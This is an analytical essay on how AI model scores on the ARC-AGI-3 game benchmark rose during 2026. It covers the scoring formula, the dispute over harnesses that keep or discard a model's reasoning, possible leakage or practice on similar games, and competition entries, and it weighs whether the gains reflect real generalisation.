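Players score highly by finishing levels in few moves. ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game, and took a roughly average action count, h, from those who finished a level. If a model needs a actions for the same level, it scores

(h / a)²,

with a cap on the credit for beating the human count. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15.

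If an agent finishes four of the five levels, taking twice as many actions as a human on each, each finished level scores (1/2)², or 25%. The game score is then 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 16.7%, compared with 66.7% for the same four levels at human speed. A fairly low score is therefore compatible with a lot of success, but a score below 1% is not, because finishing only the first level of every such game at human speed would score 6.7%.

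This rule counts only moves. A model can write thousands of tokens before each one without lowering its score, so the score measures how much experience of a game the player needs, not how much computing it uses.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average tester scored only 48% on the public games.

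### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, published in June, reports a record 1.5% for Opus 4.8.

Scores then rose quickly, but they depend heavily on the harness, the software around the model that controls its prompts, memory and tools. ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, while the provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *Results* with the October and November standard-harness scores from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

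| Release in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

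Earlier reports put Claude Fable 5.2 at 79% on the standard harness. ARC Prize lists Fable at 97.7% without naming the harness, but it is almost certainly the adapter, because the standard score is so much lower. The list also puts each GPT family in one row, so the ARC-AGI-2 scores for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 may belong to another model in the same family.

ARC Prize runs each test once. If a model's scores on the 55 semi-private games had a standard deviation of 40 points, its average would have a standard error of about 5 points. The order of the top models on the standard harness could therefore be partly luck, but the rise since March is too large to be explained by luck.

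Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose similarly earlier. The released version of OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% in June 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% in November. Some of the improvement may come from practice on a very large number of similar tasks, which ARC Prize suspects happened with its first two tests.

A high ARC-AGI-2 score doesn't guarantee a good one on ARC-AGI-3, even though both tests use coloured grids and hidden rules. Inkling 2 Small, released in November by Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.8% on the same tests. These gaps could arise because the models had practised ARC-AGI-2's format, or because they reason well about a grid in front of them but are bad at exploring. The harness may also have made them forget what they had learned.

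### The harness dispute

OpenAI argued in July that forgetting was GPT-5.6 Sol's main problem. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and using compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

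Chollet largely accepted the argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but allows general settings that any customer can use. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for different amounts of reasoning before each reply.

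| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning affects scores much more with the standard harness than with the adapter, where it hardly matters. But with the standard harness, Astra did better with no hidden reasoning than with a little, probably because that harness carries forward only the visible reply. A model without hidden reasoning has to think in its reply, so it keeps those thoughts for the next turn. That would support OpenAI's view that models score lower with the standard harness mostly because they lose memory.

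The adapter score is probably more useful than the standard harness score for judging transfer, because the adapter gives the model a memory, which the human testers also had, but no hints about the games. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness as well because it thinks a future general intelligence should manage with notes it chooses to write. Managing with such notes is also a general skill, but a different one from working out the rules of a game.

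Comparing scores from the two harnesses can also exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. The fair comparison is between their scores on the standard harness, 62.7% and 7.8%. Even that may overstate Astra's advantage, because its runs cost between $17,000 and $50,000. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* limits a run to $10,000, so ARC Prize may have tested earlier models with less computing.

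### Harnesses built for the games

Some harnesses do much more than provide memory. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested them on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of one game, TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with a Duke University harness that let it search its own history by writing Python code. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

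The first of two conclusions in *ARC-AGI-3* is that the model could read the grids and use the controls well enough, since it nearly mastered a game once it had the right support. This seems right, and it means the scores below 1% in March understated what models could do.

The second is that success with a specially built harness doesn't carry over from seen games to unseen ones. The example is weaker evidence for this, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers built the harness for. The harness helped enormously on one of the two and not at all on the other, so its effect on unseen games was uneven.

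Models scored much higher with later harnesses. With the harness from *Schema*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both finished all 25 public games, compared with 14 and 15 in ordinary coding harnesses. Fable 5 used 57% as many actions as the human baseline. But developers can study the public games freely. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) warns that these games may have been in newer models' training data, and that the models could recognise them even when the prompt hides their names. ARC Prize also published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to make the point that such scores don't measure progress.

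### Did the models generalise?

The scores on the private games are more convincing because a model can't have copied the solutions from the web. It also can't score well by trying random moves, because that would take too many actions. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

The model's notes also show it working out the rules during play. In a game called S5I5, it kept a list of where to click for each operation, the current length of each coloured mechanism and the order of its next moves. It would not have needed these notes if it had memorised the solution.

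Leaked games are a possible but weak explanation. ARC Prize had been sending the semi-private games to companies' servers since at least March, so some could have leaked. Competition entries avoid this problem because they run offline on ARC Prize's fully private games. According to Faisal, the research company Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest with 72.56%, so a system can do well on games that no company's servers have received.

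One way ARC Prize checks for leaks is by comparing scores on the public and semi-private sets, but the results are hard to interpret because it has given conflicting accounts of which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier, while the testing policy describes them as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. That difference would be unremarkable if the public games are easier, but if they are harder, it would suggest that Sol had benefited from seeing public games in training.

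Practice on other games is a more serious alternative. ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games to fill its three sets, and a large AI company could presumably commission as many. If these covered a wide enough range of mechanics, a model could learn how such games tend to work, and where to look first, without seeing any of ARC Prize's own. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this domain-specific overfitting, and ARC Prize aims to keep such systems off its official leaderboard. But its testing policy doesn't require companies to reveal whether they trained on similar games. ARC Prize relies partly on accepting only companies with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, on the theory that paying customers push them towards general ability.

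Astra's low action counts could come from good reasoning or from practice on hundreds of similar games, since either would reduce the number of experiments needed to find the rules. The comparison with human testers doesn't distinguish between the two. ARC Prize paid testers a bonus for finishing games rather than for saving moves, so they may have explored more than they needed to.

If Astra had become a much better reasoner in general, it should also have improved on many other tests. TNW reports mixed results from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Astra scored 61 on its broad Intelligence Index, the same as the model it replaced. It improved at long office-style tasks but got worse at scientific programming and at reasoning over long documents. These results fit training aimed at games or other interactive tasks better than they fit a large general improvement in reasoning.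 The index isn't decisive, though, because it may include few tasks that require exploring something unfamiliar.

Other evidence suggests that the models can handle games that weren't designed to resemble ARC's. OpenAI cites GPT-5.6 Sol winning a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial card game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. But commercial games explain their rules in words and follow conventions that are common on the web, so generalising to them is easier than generalising to ARC's games.

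*Schema* also notes that models whose training data ended before ARC-AGI-3's public release have reached 30% on the basic harness. Their pretraining data can't have included anything about the released games. But ARC Prize published three preview games in July 2025, and a company could have built similar ones for reinforcement learning.

The models have therefore probably generalised at least from one set of game rules to quite different ones. This is wider generalisation than NVARC's, whose training and test puzzles shared one format and many ideas. It is still unclear whether the skill came from training on games, on programming and other agentic tasks, or on puzzles such as Sudoku, or from the models' larger size.

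### What the open competition adds

Competition teams reveal more about their methods. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 and 87.22% on the one for ARC-AGI-2. Like Nguyen and Trinh, Frieder uses a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters. The system doesn't train on the test games. It tries a few actions, then writes confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs to files it can read later.

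So a model can learn a new game by keeping notes, without changing its weights. The system also shows that such a score is hard to attribute to one cause. One selected entry in each contest used weights trained further by reinforcement learning, but Frieder credits the results to many complementary choices in design, inference and training.

Tufa Labs made a similar point about an earlier entry, which won a prize for the best system up to the end of June. In ARC Prize's announcement, the team attributes its gains to better starting models and the ability to see images, and reports that hand-made tools made the system worse. Another prizewinner found that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden ones, as we should expect if ARC Prize succeeded in making the two sets different.

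Scores in the ARC-AGI-2 contest rose just as sharply. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the private tasks, compared with 24.03% for NVARC a year earlier. But competitors can build their systems specifically for ARC, so this increase is not evidence of transfer.

### Is reasoning tied to knowledge?

In March, *ARC-AGI-3* argued that reasoning models do well only where pretraining has covered the subject and a program can check the answers exactly. It said that people can reason about subjects they know little about, while language models "remain bound to task-specific training". If so, training on Sudoku should do little to improve a model's reasoning about subjects it doesn't already know.

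By September, ARC Prize was describing Astra as "meaningful progress towards generalization". It had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people even after the systems learned to finish the games, but Astra proved this wrong. ARC Prize still declined to call the model a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

The September result weakens the March argument but doesn't refute it. The low scores in March seemed to show that models couldn't reason without domain knowledge, but part of the problem turned out to be lost memory. Astra then nearly mastered games that require almost no specialist knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the argument.

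But these games also meet the conditions under which models should succeed, according to the March paper. A company can build similar games, a program can confirm when the player wins, and the model can practise until it knows the domain. If OpenAI did this, Astra is consistent with the paper's argument. If Astra had little practice on such games, it is a strong counterexample. OpenAI could largely settle the question by listing the kinds of environment used to train Astra.

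ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans to release in early 2027, may provide some evidence sooner. Faisal reports that it will require players to come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones. Models released before then will have had little chance to train on its format, so their first scores should be better evidence of generalisation than later ones. ARC Prize would need to test them with their memory intact from the start, or low scores could again be misleading.
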